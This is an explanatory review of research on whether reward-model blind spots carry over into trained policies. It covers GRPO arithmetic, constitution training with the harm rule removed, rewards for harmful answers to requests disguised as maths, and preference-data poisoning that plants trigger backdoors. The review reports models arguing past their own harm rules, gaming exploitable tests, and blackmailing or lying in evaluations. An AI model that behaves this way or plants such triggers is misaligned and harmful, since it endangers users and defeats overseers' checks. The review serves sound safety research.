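# Experiments testing whether reward-model blind spots transfer into trained policies

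## What a reward-model blind spot is and how to test for its transfer

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that takes a response and returns a number. Developers use that number as the signal for training a second language model, the policy, to be more useful or less likely to help with harm. A blind spot is a describable kind of request or response that the reward model consistently scores wrongly. For example, a reward model might penalize instructions for building a weapon but not instructions for insurance fraud. The blind spot transfers if the trained policy has the same gap on requests that weren't in its training. This may not happen, because a policy that has learned to refuse weapons requests might also refuse fraud requests.

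Blind spots can come from gaps in the comparisons or instructions used to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the classic method, in which annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a scoring function $r$ under which the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores matter, and the scores are extrapolated where annotators made no comparisons. Many newer pipelines replace the annotators with a judge, which is either a classifier or a language model with written grading instructions. A line missing from those instructions can be enough to create a blind spot.

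A judge makes a false accept when it rewards a response that deserved a penalty, and a false rejection when it penalises one that deserved a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, also separates random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of it. A blind spot is systematic by definition, so a policy can learn to produce or avoid the property it depends on, which would be impossible if the errors were random.

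### How a score changes a model

Much of the relevant work trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The training code then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

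A response's advantage is positive if it scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in responses with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

A KL penalty counteracts this. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model before training. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for using it, which is that without it the policy may drift far from where it began and exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward. The penalty's weight varies widely between experiments. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trains chat models against a commercial safety judge and mostly uses a weight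 of 0.001. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trains models to answer quiz questions or say "I don't know" and uses 0.2.

Each training update changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt. Training on weapons requests can therefore change how the policy responds to fraud requests, so the effect of a reward-model blind spot has to be measured by experiment.

### Three kinds of hole

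"The judge misses fraud" can mean at least three different things for training, and the advantage formula pulls them apart.

In an invented example, the policy receives a request for a fraud scheme and writes five bare refusals, one refusal that adds some safe help (such as how to dispute a rejected claim), and two harmful answers. The working judge adds a safety score to a helpfulness score. The safety score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. The helpfulness score is 0 for a bare refusal, 0.1 for the refusal with safe help, and 0.2 for a harmful answer, because it gives the user what they asked for. Each cell below gives the reward and then the advantage.

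| Response | Working judge | Silent hole | Leftover helpfulness | Reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal (5) | 1.0 → +0.53 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → −0.73 | 0.0 → −0.61 |
| Refusal with safe help (1) | 1.1 → +0.81 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.1 → +0.44 | 0.1 → −0.41 |
| Harmful answer (2) | 0.2 → −1.72 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.2 → +1.60 | 1.2 → +1.73 |

With the working judge the mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.36, and the harmful answers take a heavy penalty.

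In the silent hole, the judge gives refusal and compliance the same score, and the helpfulness part is switched off too. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Training code typically adds a tiny constant to the denominator, 0.0001 in Yue and Vance's runs, to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes nothing to the learning signal, however many of its responses were wrong. The reward therefore doesn't push the policy toward or away from fraud. Training on other prompts can still change behaviour here, while the KL penalty pulls it back toward the starting behaviour. Some variants of GRPO discard groups whose responses all get the same reward, which removes the penalty on those prompts as well.

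In the leftover-helpfulness case, the safety verdict passes every answer, but the helpfulness score still counts. The reward gap between a harmful answer and a bare refusal is only 0.2, a quarter of the gap under the working judge. Yet the harmful answers get a push of +1.60, almost as strong as the earlier −1.72 in the opposite direction, because of the division by the standard deviation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this division as a benefit because it makes prompts with different reward ranges count alike, but it also gives a small leftover preference full weight. An ablation in *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026), on models that must decide which instructions in outside data to follow, is consistent with this. Removing the reward for rejecting harmful instructions while keeping the other terms shifted the policy toward over-compliance.

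When the judge's verdict is reversed, it rewards compliance directly. Harmful answers score +1.73, and both kinds of refusal score below zero. With leftover helpfulness, a refusal that offered safe help still scored +0.44, which gave the policy a harmless way to raise its score. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) vary the sign of a helpfulness judge's score. The judge is instructed to rate "DELIVERY, not propriety", and its score counts positively when a harmful request is rewritten as a math problem and negatively when the same request is in plain words.

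For judges that simply pass or fail a response, one number places a hole on this scale. Call $\rho^+$ the share of harmful responses in the region that the judge accepts, and $\rho^-$ the share of safe ones that it rejects. A safe response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a harmful one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Gupta and Joshi use $J$ for a checker as a whole, but an experimenter can also compute it within one category. A perfect judge has $J=1$, one that accepts everything has $J=0$ (the silent hole), and one that reverses every verdict has $J=-1$. A judge that misses 60% of the harmful fraud answers and rejects no safe ones has $J=0.4$. If its misses fall at random, it still pushes the policy toward refusal, but more weakly. The theory that Gupta and Joshi summarise predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, undirected drift when it is zero,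 and collapse when it is negative.

A truly silent hole is hard to build when the judge returns a probability. Lee and colleagues use one minus the judge's probability of harm as the reward. Suppose such a judge gives harmful fraud answers a probability of 0.02 and refusals 0.01. It has missed the harm by any sensible threshold, but it still ranks the responses correctly, and after dividing by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are nearly as large as those from a judge that caught everything. If the two scores were swapped, the hole would be a reversal. To tell which kind of hole a judge has, an experimenter therefore has to check how it orders the responses within a group, not just its verdicts.

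### Two judges, one difference

The basic test needs two judges that differ only in the blind spot. One has full coverage. For the other, the experimenter has removed or corrupted the correct verdicts on one harm category, request style or question type, which is called the uncovered region. Everything else is the covered region. The experimenter then trains two copies of the same starting model, one against each judge, using the same prompts and settings. Some of the prompts must come from the uncovered region, because otherwise the judge's errors there never affect the reward. The copy trained against the full-coverage judge is the full-coverage control.

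After training, a separate reference judge that is never used in the reward measures the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. The judge measures this for the starting model and both trained copies, inside and outside the region, on requests that none of them trained on. New requests matter because a policy can memorise a wrongly rewarded answer to one prompt without learning anything about the category.

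Yue and Vance apply the same logic to quiz questions. They change a grader's verdicts on twelve training answers by hand, hold everything else fixed, and look at new questions of the same type. Because their graders err by false rejection, they count needless "I don't know" replies instead of harmful answers.

From the three compliance rates inside the region comes the share of the safety gain obtained without coverage:

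$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{start} - \text{holed}}{\text{start} - \text{full}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting model complies with 40% of fraud requests, the full-coverage control with 4%, and the policy trained with the holed judge with 30%. Full-coverage training lowered compliance by 36 points and training with the holed judge lowered it by 10, so the share is 10/36, or 28%.

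A share near 1 means that the policy became about as safe on fraud as it would have if the judge had covered fraud. A share near 0 means that training changed the policy's safety on fraud little, and a negative share means that training made the policy less safe on fraud. For example, if the holed policy had ended at 58%, the share would be −18/36, or −50%.

Transfer is the change that the judge's error caused, so it should be measured against the full-coverage control. With the hole, the rate fell from 40% to 30%, but in the control it fell to 4%. The hole therefore prevented 26 points of improvement, or 72% of the available gain.

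The ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. If the starting model complies with 5% of requests and the control with 4%, one percentage point of noise in the holed run changes the share by 100 percentage points. A starting model that nearly always refuses is also a poor subject because eight refusals with equal scores give zero advantages, even under a perfect judge, so the model learns nothing from them with either judge.

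Spillover is the same comparison made outside the region. Suppose the starting model complies with 38% of the other harmful requests, the control with 5% and the holed policy with 9%. The spillover is 9 − 5 = 4 points, or 12% of the 33-point reduction that full coverage produced there. A negative figure would mean that the policy trained with the holed judge was safer than the control on the covered categories.

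These numbers are also a reason to report amounts as well as proportions. With equal numbers of prompts inside and outside the blind spot, fraud accounted for about half of the starting model's harmful answers (40 fraud, 38 other). It accounts for 77% of the holed policy's (30 fraud, 9 other), even though the number of harmful fraud answers fell. Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration. They reserve the word escape for an increase in the amount of harm inside the judge's blind spot, which someone who saw only the 77% might wrongly report.

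### What the policy might do with the hole

There are three rival predictions: the policy copies the hole, exaggerates it, or stays safe there anyway.

A policy may copy the judge's blind spot because reinforcement learning optimises what the judge rewards, whatever its designers intended. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies anything the checker accepts, including false accepts. If the category is easy to recognise from the request, the policy can refuse weapons requests and answer fraud requests without conflict. When a policy copies a silent hole, fraud compliance stays near its starting rate, partly because of the KL penalty, and the share stays near 0. When it copies a hole with leftover helpfulness or a reversed verdict, compliance rises and the share is negative.

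Exaggeration means that the policy goes further than the judge. Yue and Vance argue that this can happen because networks learn patterns before they memorise exceptions, and favour rules that are easy to read off the input. It is easier to recognise a fraud question than to predict which fraud answers an inconsistent judge would let through. The policy can therefore learn a general rule from what is only a difference of degree in the judge.

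The arithmetic of GRPO can have the same effect. Suppose a judge misses harm on 60% of fraud prompts, the rewards are those in the table, and the policy cannot tell the missed prompts from the caught ones. A harmful answer beats a bare refusal by 0.2 on the missed prompts and loses by 0.8 on the others, so refusing earns more reward on average. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, and if the groups hold similar mixes of responses, the 0.2 and 0.8 gaps produce updates of equal size. Because the missed prompts outnumber the others 60 to 40, the policy drifts toward answering all fraud requests, well past the judge's 60% miss rate. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the same judge would teach refusal. To measure exaggeration inside a blind spot, an experimenter needs a judge that misses only some of the harm there, and has to compare its miss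 rate with the policy's compliance rate. If the judge misses everything in the region, compliance there has little room to exceed the miss rate, and any excess would have to appear as spillover outside it.

The hopeful prediction is that the policy stays safe in the blind spot because it has learned a general idea of harm, or just a single habit of refusing that covers many categories. Most models already refuse many requests before this kind of training, and rewards for refusing weapons or self-harm requests strengthen weights that fraud requests also use. Khursheed and colleagues found a hint of this: a model they trained on a written code of conduct without its rule against harm still gave very few harmful answers to disguised requests. The KL penalty works against this outcome, as does the reward for being helpful on harmless requests close to the blind spot, such as honest questions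 about insurance claims, which may loosen refusals within it.

The silent hole is the cleanest test of whether the policy copies the blind spot or stays safe, because no reward inside the region favours either. A share near 1 there must come from generalisation from the covered categories. Leftover helpfulness is a harder test, because the policy's general idea of harm has to outweigh a consistent reward for compliance. With a reversed verdict, higher compliance inside the region is expected, so the measurement of interest is the spillover outside it.

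## Deleting the harm rule, and exempting one style of request from it

The most direct way to give a reward model a blind spot is to leave harm out of its training data. Anthropic did this while building its early assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers. For the first, workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percent. The reward models trained only on helpfulness data scored significantly below chance on the harmlessness comparisons.

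A judge with no preference between the responses would get half the pairs right by chance, so a score below chance means the judge picks the wrong response more often than the right one. These judges had learned to prefer the response that gives users what they ask for, which is usually the wrong one when the request is harmful. Removing the data about harm therefore doesn't leave a judge without a preference on these pairs unless something also removes its preference for helpfulness.

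The effect is easier to see in newer tests. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public comparison data. They trained a third of the models on only the helpfulness part, a third on only the harmlessness part, and a third on both. The table shows the percentage of response pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

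| Correct ranking | Helpfulness data only | Both | Harmlessness data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2 | 41.6 | 95.8 |
| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7 | 87.0 | 99.0 |
| Refuse an unsafe request with a safe-sounding twin | 11.5 | 86.1 | 98.7 |
| Answer a safe request that sounds unsafe | 91.4 | 63.9 | 5.8 |

The helpfulness-only judges almost never preferred a refusal of a dangerous request. The judges trained on both kinds of data (middle column) still ranked most of the dangerous pairs wrongly, so a control intended to have full coverage may not have it, even if its training data includes every category.

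Tanwar and Atanasova also switched off the 10% of neurons most active on helpfulness data. Accuracy on the tests that call for refusal rose by 7 to 16 points. This fits the idea that the judges were actively preferring compliance, but it's weak evidence. Switching off the neurons also pushed all the scores closer to zero, and noisier scores alone would raise such low accuracy toward 50%.

They trained no policies, but Anthropic already had. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) compared a policy trained with a helpfulness-only reward model to one whose reward model had learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Both runs started from a pretrained language model and used the same prompts, which included about 491,000 machine-written attempts to provoke harmful responses and 474,000 requests for help. A separate model then scored 256 responses to each of 64 new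 prompts meant to provoke harm. The helpfulness-only policy became more harmful as training went on, while the other became less harmful.

This is close to the two-judge design, with all of harm as the uncovered region, and the policy reproduced the blind spot. The researchers caution that the scale of the harm scores may be poorly calibrated, though this would not easily make the two curves move in opposite directions. The setup also favoured transfer, because a pretrained model has little tendency to refuse and a large share of the prompts fell within the blind spot.

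The over-compliance in *Identify, Classify, Act* follows the same pattern. It occurred when the reward for rejecting harmful instructions was removed. Removing the reward for following harmless instructions instead caused over-refusal, and neither reward could replace the other. When one of two opposed rewards is removed, the policy shifts toward the behavior that is still rewarded.

### A constitution without its harm rule

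Khursheed and colleagues deleted the harm rule from a newer training process and got a different result. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a short constitution with five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, favour America, and avoid harm. They included the cheese and America rules because the original model lacks those preferences, which makes it easy to tell whether the training worked.

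In the first of three training stages, the model learned from 25 million tokens of invented documents that describe an assistant following the rules. The second stage used 5,104 worked examples, which the researchers made by having gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in its instructions and then filtering the answers. They trained the model to give the same answers without the constitution in view. The last stage was 60 steps of GRPO, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it broke no rule and helped the user, and 0 otherwise.

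To delete the harm rule, the researchers cut the section on harm from the version of the constitution that states its rules without reasons. They also removed the harm criteria from the judges that filtered the examples and supplied the reward, then repeated all three stages. The model still learned everything else, and by the end it chose the listed cheese every time and the American company 98% of the time.

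The experiment measured harm with 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests that none of the models trained on. The original gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers when the requests were in plain words, so they could not show an improvement. Another model therefore rewrote each request as a mathematics problem, with variables, constraints and something to maximise. The original gpt-oss-20b answered 8.1% of the rewritten requests harmfully.

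| Model | Before harmful answers earn reward | After 60 steps of rewarding them |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8.1% | 81.9% |
| Constitution with the harm rule | 0.3% | 55.0–64.3% |
| Constitution without the harm rule | 0.3–0.7% | 58.7% |

The 0.3% in the second row comes from the constitution that states its rules without reasons, which is the proper control. The range beside it covers all three versions of the constitution. In the bottom row, the model scored 0.7% after the worked examples and 0.3% after reinforcement learning.

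The model without the rule got all of the safety gain, since the share obtained without coverage is (8.1 − 0.3)/(8.1 − 0.3) = 1. With the 0.7% figure, the share is 0.95. On 313 requests, these rates amount to one or two harmful answers, compared with about 25 for the original model. The improvement over the original model is therefore clear, but the difference between 0.3% and 0.7% is about one request. Khursheed and colleagues ran the training only once for each constitution, so chance could also hide a small effect of the rule.

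A model that never learned the harm rule is apparently no easier to corrupt afterwards than models that did. Its 58.7% in the last column falls within their range. All the constitution-trained models resisted better than the original did, including the one that never learned the harm rule, so the rule can't be the reason.

### What could have stood in for the rule

The 0.3% doesn't support the hopeful prediction that a general idea of harm keeps a policy safe. Deleting the harm rule left no category of harm covered, so the policy couldn't have learned a lesson about weapons and applied it to fraud. The safety improvement came from the rules about cheese, America, honesty and evaluations, from the training format, or from gpt-oss-20b's existing behavior.

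The model's existing habits probably matter most. The original model already refused every plain request, so it only had to recognise the same requests in mathematical form. The worked examples may have taught it to check for them. gpt-oss-20b, which produced the examples, was told to analyse each request using the relevant parts of the constitution before answering, and 2,052 of the examples were ordinary mathematics problems. A model that has learned to consider its rules before solving a mathematics problem may notice that the problem is about making a weapon. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by running the same training with a constitution that mentions only an unrelated topic, such as cheese.

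The judge contributed very little to this result. The rate had already fallen to 0.7% after training on the documents and examples, before the judge gave any rewards, and it ended at 0.3%. Reinforcement learning could not have lowered the rate much below 0.7% with any judge. At most, the stripped judge could have undone the earlier progress, but the rate did not rise.

In theory, deleting the harm criteria should have pushed the policy toward harmful answers. A response still had to help the user to earn a reward, and without those criteria a harmful answer counts as help while a refusal doesn't, so the judge's ranking of the two should reverse. But the policy may rarely have encountered this reversal in training. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the training questions, with instructions to prefer ordinary useful requests over obvious tests and not to force a refusal. If few questions asked for anything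 harmful, few groups of responses contained both a refusal and a harmful answer for the judge to rank. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also has its own safety training and might mark a harmful answer as unhelpful even without the harm criteria. Finding out would require having it score a batch of harmful answers with those criteria removed.

Deleting the rule from the documents, examples and judge all at once had no visible effect. This makes it less of a problem than usual that the effects of the three deletions can't be separated. Deleting the rule from the judge alone would probably have changed nothing either, at least with these questions and this starting model.

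Two interpretations remain possible. One is that a model can become less willing to answer disguised harmful requests without training on any rule about harm. The other is that a model's existing refusals can persist through further training that doesn't address harm, as long as that training seldom rewards harmful answers. The contrast with Anthropic's helpfulness-only policy, which began without a comparable habit of refusal and constantly encountered harmful prompts, fits the second interpretation.

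### Rewarding harm only when it looks like mathematics

The second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues deliberately includes harmful prompts that fall in the reward model's blind spot. Each training step used 16 harmful requests, 8 borderline ones and 8 ordinary chat requests, each both in plain form and rewritten as mathematics. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of the resulting 64 prompts.

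The judge gave each response two scores from 0 to 5, one for how completely it covered the request and one for how usable it was, and the reward was their sum divided by 10. On the judge's written scale, a bare refusal scores 1 for coverage and 0 for usability, so it earns 0.1, while a complete answer earns 1.0. The sign was flipped for plain harmful requests, so refusing one earns −0.1 and answering it completely earns −1.0.

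The original model already gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time, so this reward had some to reinforce. Standard GRPO reinforces rare answers very strongly. If one response in a group of 16 is a complete answer and the rest are refusals, the answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each refusal gets −0.26.

The original model's rate rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps and to 92% after 120. The policy had learned not to refuse requests written in mathematical form, and it applied this to harmful requests it had never seen. The training requests came from HarmBench and the test requests from a different collection, so memorised answers alone can't explain the increase.

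The trained policy applied the exemption much less to other styles. The researchers rewrote the test requests as programming tasks, as scenes in which one character asks another for help, and as requests beginning with "Hypothetically". Harmful answers rose somewhat for the programming tasks but barely for the other two styles or for plain requests. The low rate on plain requests is unsurprising, because training penalised harmful answers to them. The results for the scenes and hypothetical requests are more informative, because training neither rewarded nor penalised harmful answers to those. Harmful answers probably rose more for programming tasks because these resemble mathematics, with defined inputs and constraints on the output.

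So the exemption carried over from one set of harmful requests to another, but mostly only for requests in the exempted style. Training made this boundary unusually easy to learn, because every harmful request appeared both in that style and outside it, with opposite rewards. An accidental blind spot wouldn't come with such matched pairs, so the policy might learn its boundary less precisely.

In a further run, harmful answers spread temporarily to requests without the signal. The signal was an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders and says they mark down hedging, much like the hidden triggers that attackers can plant through preference data. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the test requests with or without the paragraph. Midway through training, it answered up to a third of the requests harmfully without the paragraph. After 150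 steps, it answered 96% of them harmfully with the paragraph and under 1% without it. The reported spillover would therefore have depended heavily on when the model was tested.

The exemption also applied to a paraphrase of the paragraph that shared none of its key words. It was weaker for versions in which the requester denied being a grader. The policy had evidently learned something about the paragraph's meaning as well as its wording.

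A group of identical refusals produces no advantages, so it isn't obvious why this run worked. The borderline requests may explain it. The judge rewarded full answers to them both with and without the paragraph, so the policy could have become more compliant there first and then begun to produce occasional harmful answers, which the reward would amplify.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the rewards in these runs and, under different instructions, also rated the harm in the test answers, which is weaker than using a separate reference judge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rescored 300 of the requests and agreed closely with Sonnet's ratings (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so the main result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

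### How much the harmful prompts and the other rewards matter

In a control run, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in mathematical form with harmless prompts. They left the rest of training unchanged, including the penalty for plain harmful requests and the reward for answering harmless requests in mathematical form. The constitution-trained models' rate of harmful answers to mathematical requests rose only to about that of the original model before training, roughly 8%. Most of the damage in the main experiment therefore came from rewarding harmful answers directly.

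The remaining rise occurred in models that had started at 1.4% or less, even though no reward during the control favoured a harmful answer in mathematical form. Rewards for helpful answers to harmless and borderline prompts seem to have been enough to reduce the safety the constitution had added. A policy could therefore lose some safety in a judge's blind spot even if no training prompt falls within it.

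Teaching the constitution beforehand slowed the main effect but did not prevent it. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained models averaged 60% harmful answers, compared with 82% for the original. After 120 steps, they were at 85% to 91%, compared with 92% for the original.

In another experiment, the researchers still rewarded harmful answers to requests in mathematical form but had the constitution judge score all other prompts, including the plain harmful ones. The six constitution-trained models that they followed to the end were at 16% to 32% after 60 steps and 57% to 73% after 120. The original model, trained with the same mixture of rewards, reached 67% in the first 60 steps. Correct verdicts on the other prompts delayed the transfer, and a short training run would have made the delay look like protection.

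It is much less clear whether partial coverage helps. In some runs the constitution judge scored only the plain prompts, and in others only the harmless and borderline prompts in mathematical form. After 60 steps, the model whose constitution says its rules bind simply because they are written there did well in both kinds of run, at 19% to 32%, while the model whose constitution gives no reasons did badly in both, at 45% to 59%. For now, chance explains this difference well enough without a theory about reasons for rules, because each constitution went through its initial training only once and the advantage didn't appear in the other settings.

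### What the models wrote before answering

gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, and none of the judges saw or scored this text. Khursheed and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash label it for every harmful answer. After 120 steps, the constitution-trained models argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply. One decided that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Others reasoned that a credit card crime was non-lethal, or that the user only wanted an analysis. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers. It often treated the request as an optimisation problem and got on with it.

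The constitution-trained models had evidently not lost the ability to recognise harm. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning called the request harmful or stopped to ask whether to answer it. For the original model the figure was about 24%. This is bad news for the idea that a general concept of harm will protect a policy in its judge's blind spot. Here the concept was present and in use, and the policy learned to argue its way past it because the reward favoured the answer. (A model's written reasoning may not be what determines its answer, so the labels show that the model identified the harm more securely than they show why it went ahead.)

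Reminding the models of their rules helped a little. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution, and compared this with a neutral opening that restates the problem. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 comparisons. In 524 of those, the model refused only with the reminder, for a net gain in refusals of about 11 percentage points. Putting the entire constitution in the instructions made all 12 models tested answer less often, but they still answered far more often than before training.

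### Effects outside the exempted style

The policies almost always refused plain harmful requests, but spillover appeared in two other tests. One places the model in a simulated office, where it can leak confidential documents, blackmail someone or let a person die. Every model took harmful actions there more often after the mathematical training. The rate was 6 to 11 points lower in the control without harmful mathematical requests than in the corresponding main run, so the rewarded harmful answers appear to be responsible. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the original model lied more often after the training, while the constitution-trained models barely changed.

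Khursheed and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on cheating, in which the reward's blind spot depends on the task's format. They trained models on programming tasks whose tests could be gamed, thereby rewarding what the constitution's first rule forbids. They then counted hacks on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. The original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%, while two constitution-trained models reached 52% and 13%. After training on programming tasks whose graded tests couldn't be edited, the same two models had rates of 0.5% and 6.4%, so programming practice alone doesn't account for the cheating.

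The researchers then added conversational questions to the training, some of them about not gaming a metric, and the constitution judge scored the answers correctly. These answers made up about a quarter of the text that the models generated in each step. Hacking didn't fall on the programming tasks, where the tests still rewarded it. The judge's verdicts did carry over to tasks that resembled the conversations it had scored. On written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the two models cheated 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the added questions were ordinary chat.

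## Reward models that approve harm behind a trigger or in one category

In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, mathematical form was the policy's cue that a harmful answer would earn a reward. Security researchers worried about sabotage had earlier run similar experiments with a secret word in place of the mathematics. Someone paid to compare responses could reverse the labels on requests that contain the word (the trigger), and the resulting reward model would approve of harm whenever the trigger appeared. The blind spot therefore has a sharp boundary, set by whether the trigger is present. The researchers also measured the reward model and the policy separately, which shows how much of the damage transfers from the reward model to the policy.

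### A secret word in the preference data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated this attack on Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons. They added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs so that the more harmful response was marked as better. They trained reward models on the altered data, then optimised policies against them with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked the harmless response higher, and whether the policy became harmful when the trigger was present.

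| Labels reversed | Correct without trigger | Correct with trigger | Policy harmful with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Poisoning only 0.5% of the labels, or 212 comparisons, lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 42.5%. Changing the policy required about ten times as many poisoned labels.

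This may be partly because a reward model with 42% accuracy is close to guessing. It prefers harmful responses only slightly and inconsistently, so its blind spot is closer to a missing preference than to a fully reversed one. With 5% of the labels reversed, the reward model picks the harmful response in 72% of triggered pairs, about as often as it picks the harmless one in pairs without the trigger.

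That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model barely changed between 4% and 5% while the policy changed a lot. The policy trained on the same prompts as the reward model, so more reversed labels also meant more triggered prompts during reinforcement learning. When Rando and Tramèr trained the policy for two passes over the prompts instead of one, reversing 3% of the labels was enough, although the effect was weaker than with 5% and one pass. The 5% figure therefore depends on how often the policy trains on triggered prompts and for how long, as well as on how badly the reward model is damaged.

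To measure harm, they ran the policy on 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored its answers with a clean reward model, meaning one trained on the original labels. They deleted the trigger from the prompt before scoring, so any difference in score had to come from the answers. The clean model ranks only about 73% of test pairs correctly, and its average score doesn't show what share of the answers was harmful.

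Model size made no visible difference. Policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters both became harmful at 5%, and reversed labels damaged reward models of the two sizes about equally. But the sizes are close together, and both policies were trained against the smaller reward model, so this is weak evidence about much larger systems.

The average score on prompts without the trigger held steady as the share of reversed labels grew, so by this measure the blind spot stayed confined to prompts with the trigger. In the published samples, however, the policies trained with 10% reversed labels answer harmful prompts without the trigger with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but far from a good refusal.

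Rando and Tramèr also tested whether topic matters, by adding the trigger only to conversations about murder. Reversing 3% of the labels was now enough for the attack to succeed with a single pass. The policy became harmful on triggered prompts about murder, but only to a limited extent on triggered prompts about other topics. When the trigger was spread across all topics, a successful attack also worked on topics that were not in the training data.

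Reinforcement learning was necessary for the broad effect. Supervised training on the same altered data did not make the trigger work on new prompts. However, a model that learns a preference won't necessarily act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. With 10% of the pairs corrupted, the models' answers to new prompts only partly reflected the learned preference. DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another, so the favoured response can still be unlikely.

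### Triggers made of ordinary language

Two later attacks used features of ordinary requests instead of an artificial secret word, which makes them more like an accidental blind spot.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a policy write longer answers to questions that begin with a common question word. They chose length because commercial services charge by the token and they wanted a goal that would leave the model's safety intact. They reversed 5% of the labels, trained a reward model and optimised a policy against it. The table compares models trained on the original and altered labels.

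| Original → altered labels | With the trigger word | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model ranks the longer response higher | 32.9% → 64.8% | 43.6% → 44.3% |
| Average answer length in tokens | 65 → 81 | 62 → 71 |
| Reward model ranks the safer response higher | 71.0% → 60.2% | 69.7% → 70.1% |
| Harmful answers from the policy | 1.9% → 2.6% | 8.5% → 14.3% |

The reward model learned almost perfectly to distinguish questions with the trigger word from those without it, but the policy's answers grew in both cases, by 16 tokens with the trigger word and by 9 without it. More than half of the effect therefore also appeared without the trigger. Compared directly with the policy trained on the original labels, this policy gave the longer answer to 70% of questions with the trigger word and 54% of those without.

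The reward model became worse at judging safety only on questions with the trigger word, but the policy's harmful answers increased mainly on questions without it. Answer length doesn't explain this, because when Wang and colleagues chose the reversed pairs less selectively, answers to questions without the trigger word became slightly shorter and the harmful share rose further, to 19.6%. The results have no error bars, so ordinary variation between training runs could be responsible. Either way, the reward model's intact safety score on questions without the trigger word did not guarantee that the policy would be equally safe on them.

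This result is weaker than Rando and Tramèr's because longer answers aren't inherently harmful and the policy also gave them when the trigger word was absent. The word is common, which may have made it harder to learn as an exception. The reward also did little to discourage longer answers in that case, whereas Rando and Tramèr's reward model still penalized harmful answers to prompts without the trigger.

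In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) defined the trigger by its meaning. They reversed labels to favour harmful answers to violent requests that came with an angry outburst, then tested the policies on outbursts with new wording. Most of their experiments used DPO, but they repeated some with a reward model and PPO on two small models. With 1% of the labels reversed, the PPO policies gave harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests with newly worded outbursts. With 10% reversed, they did so for 69% and 75%.

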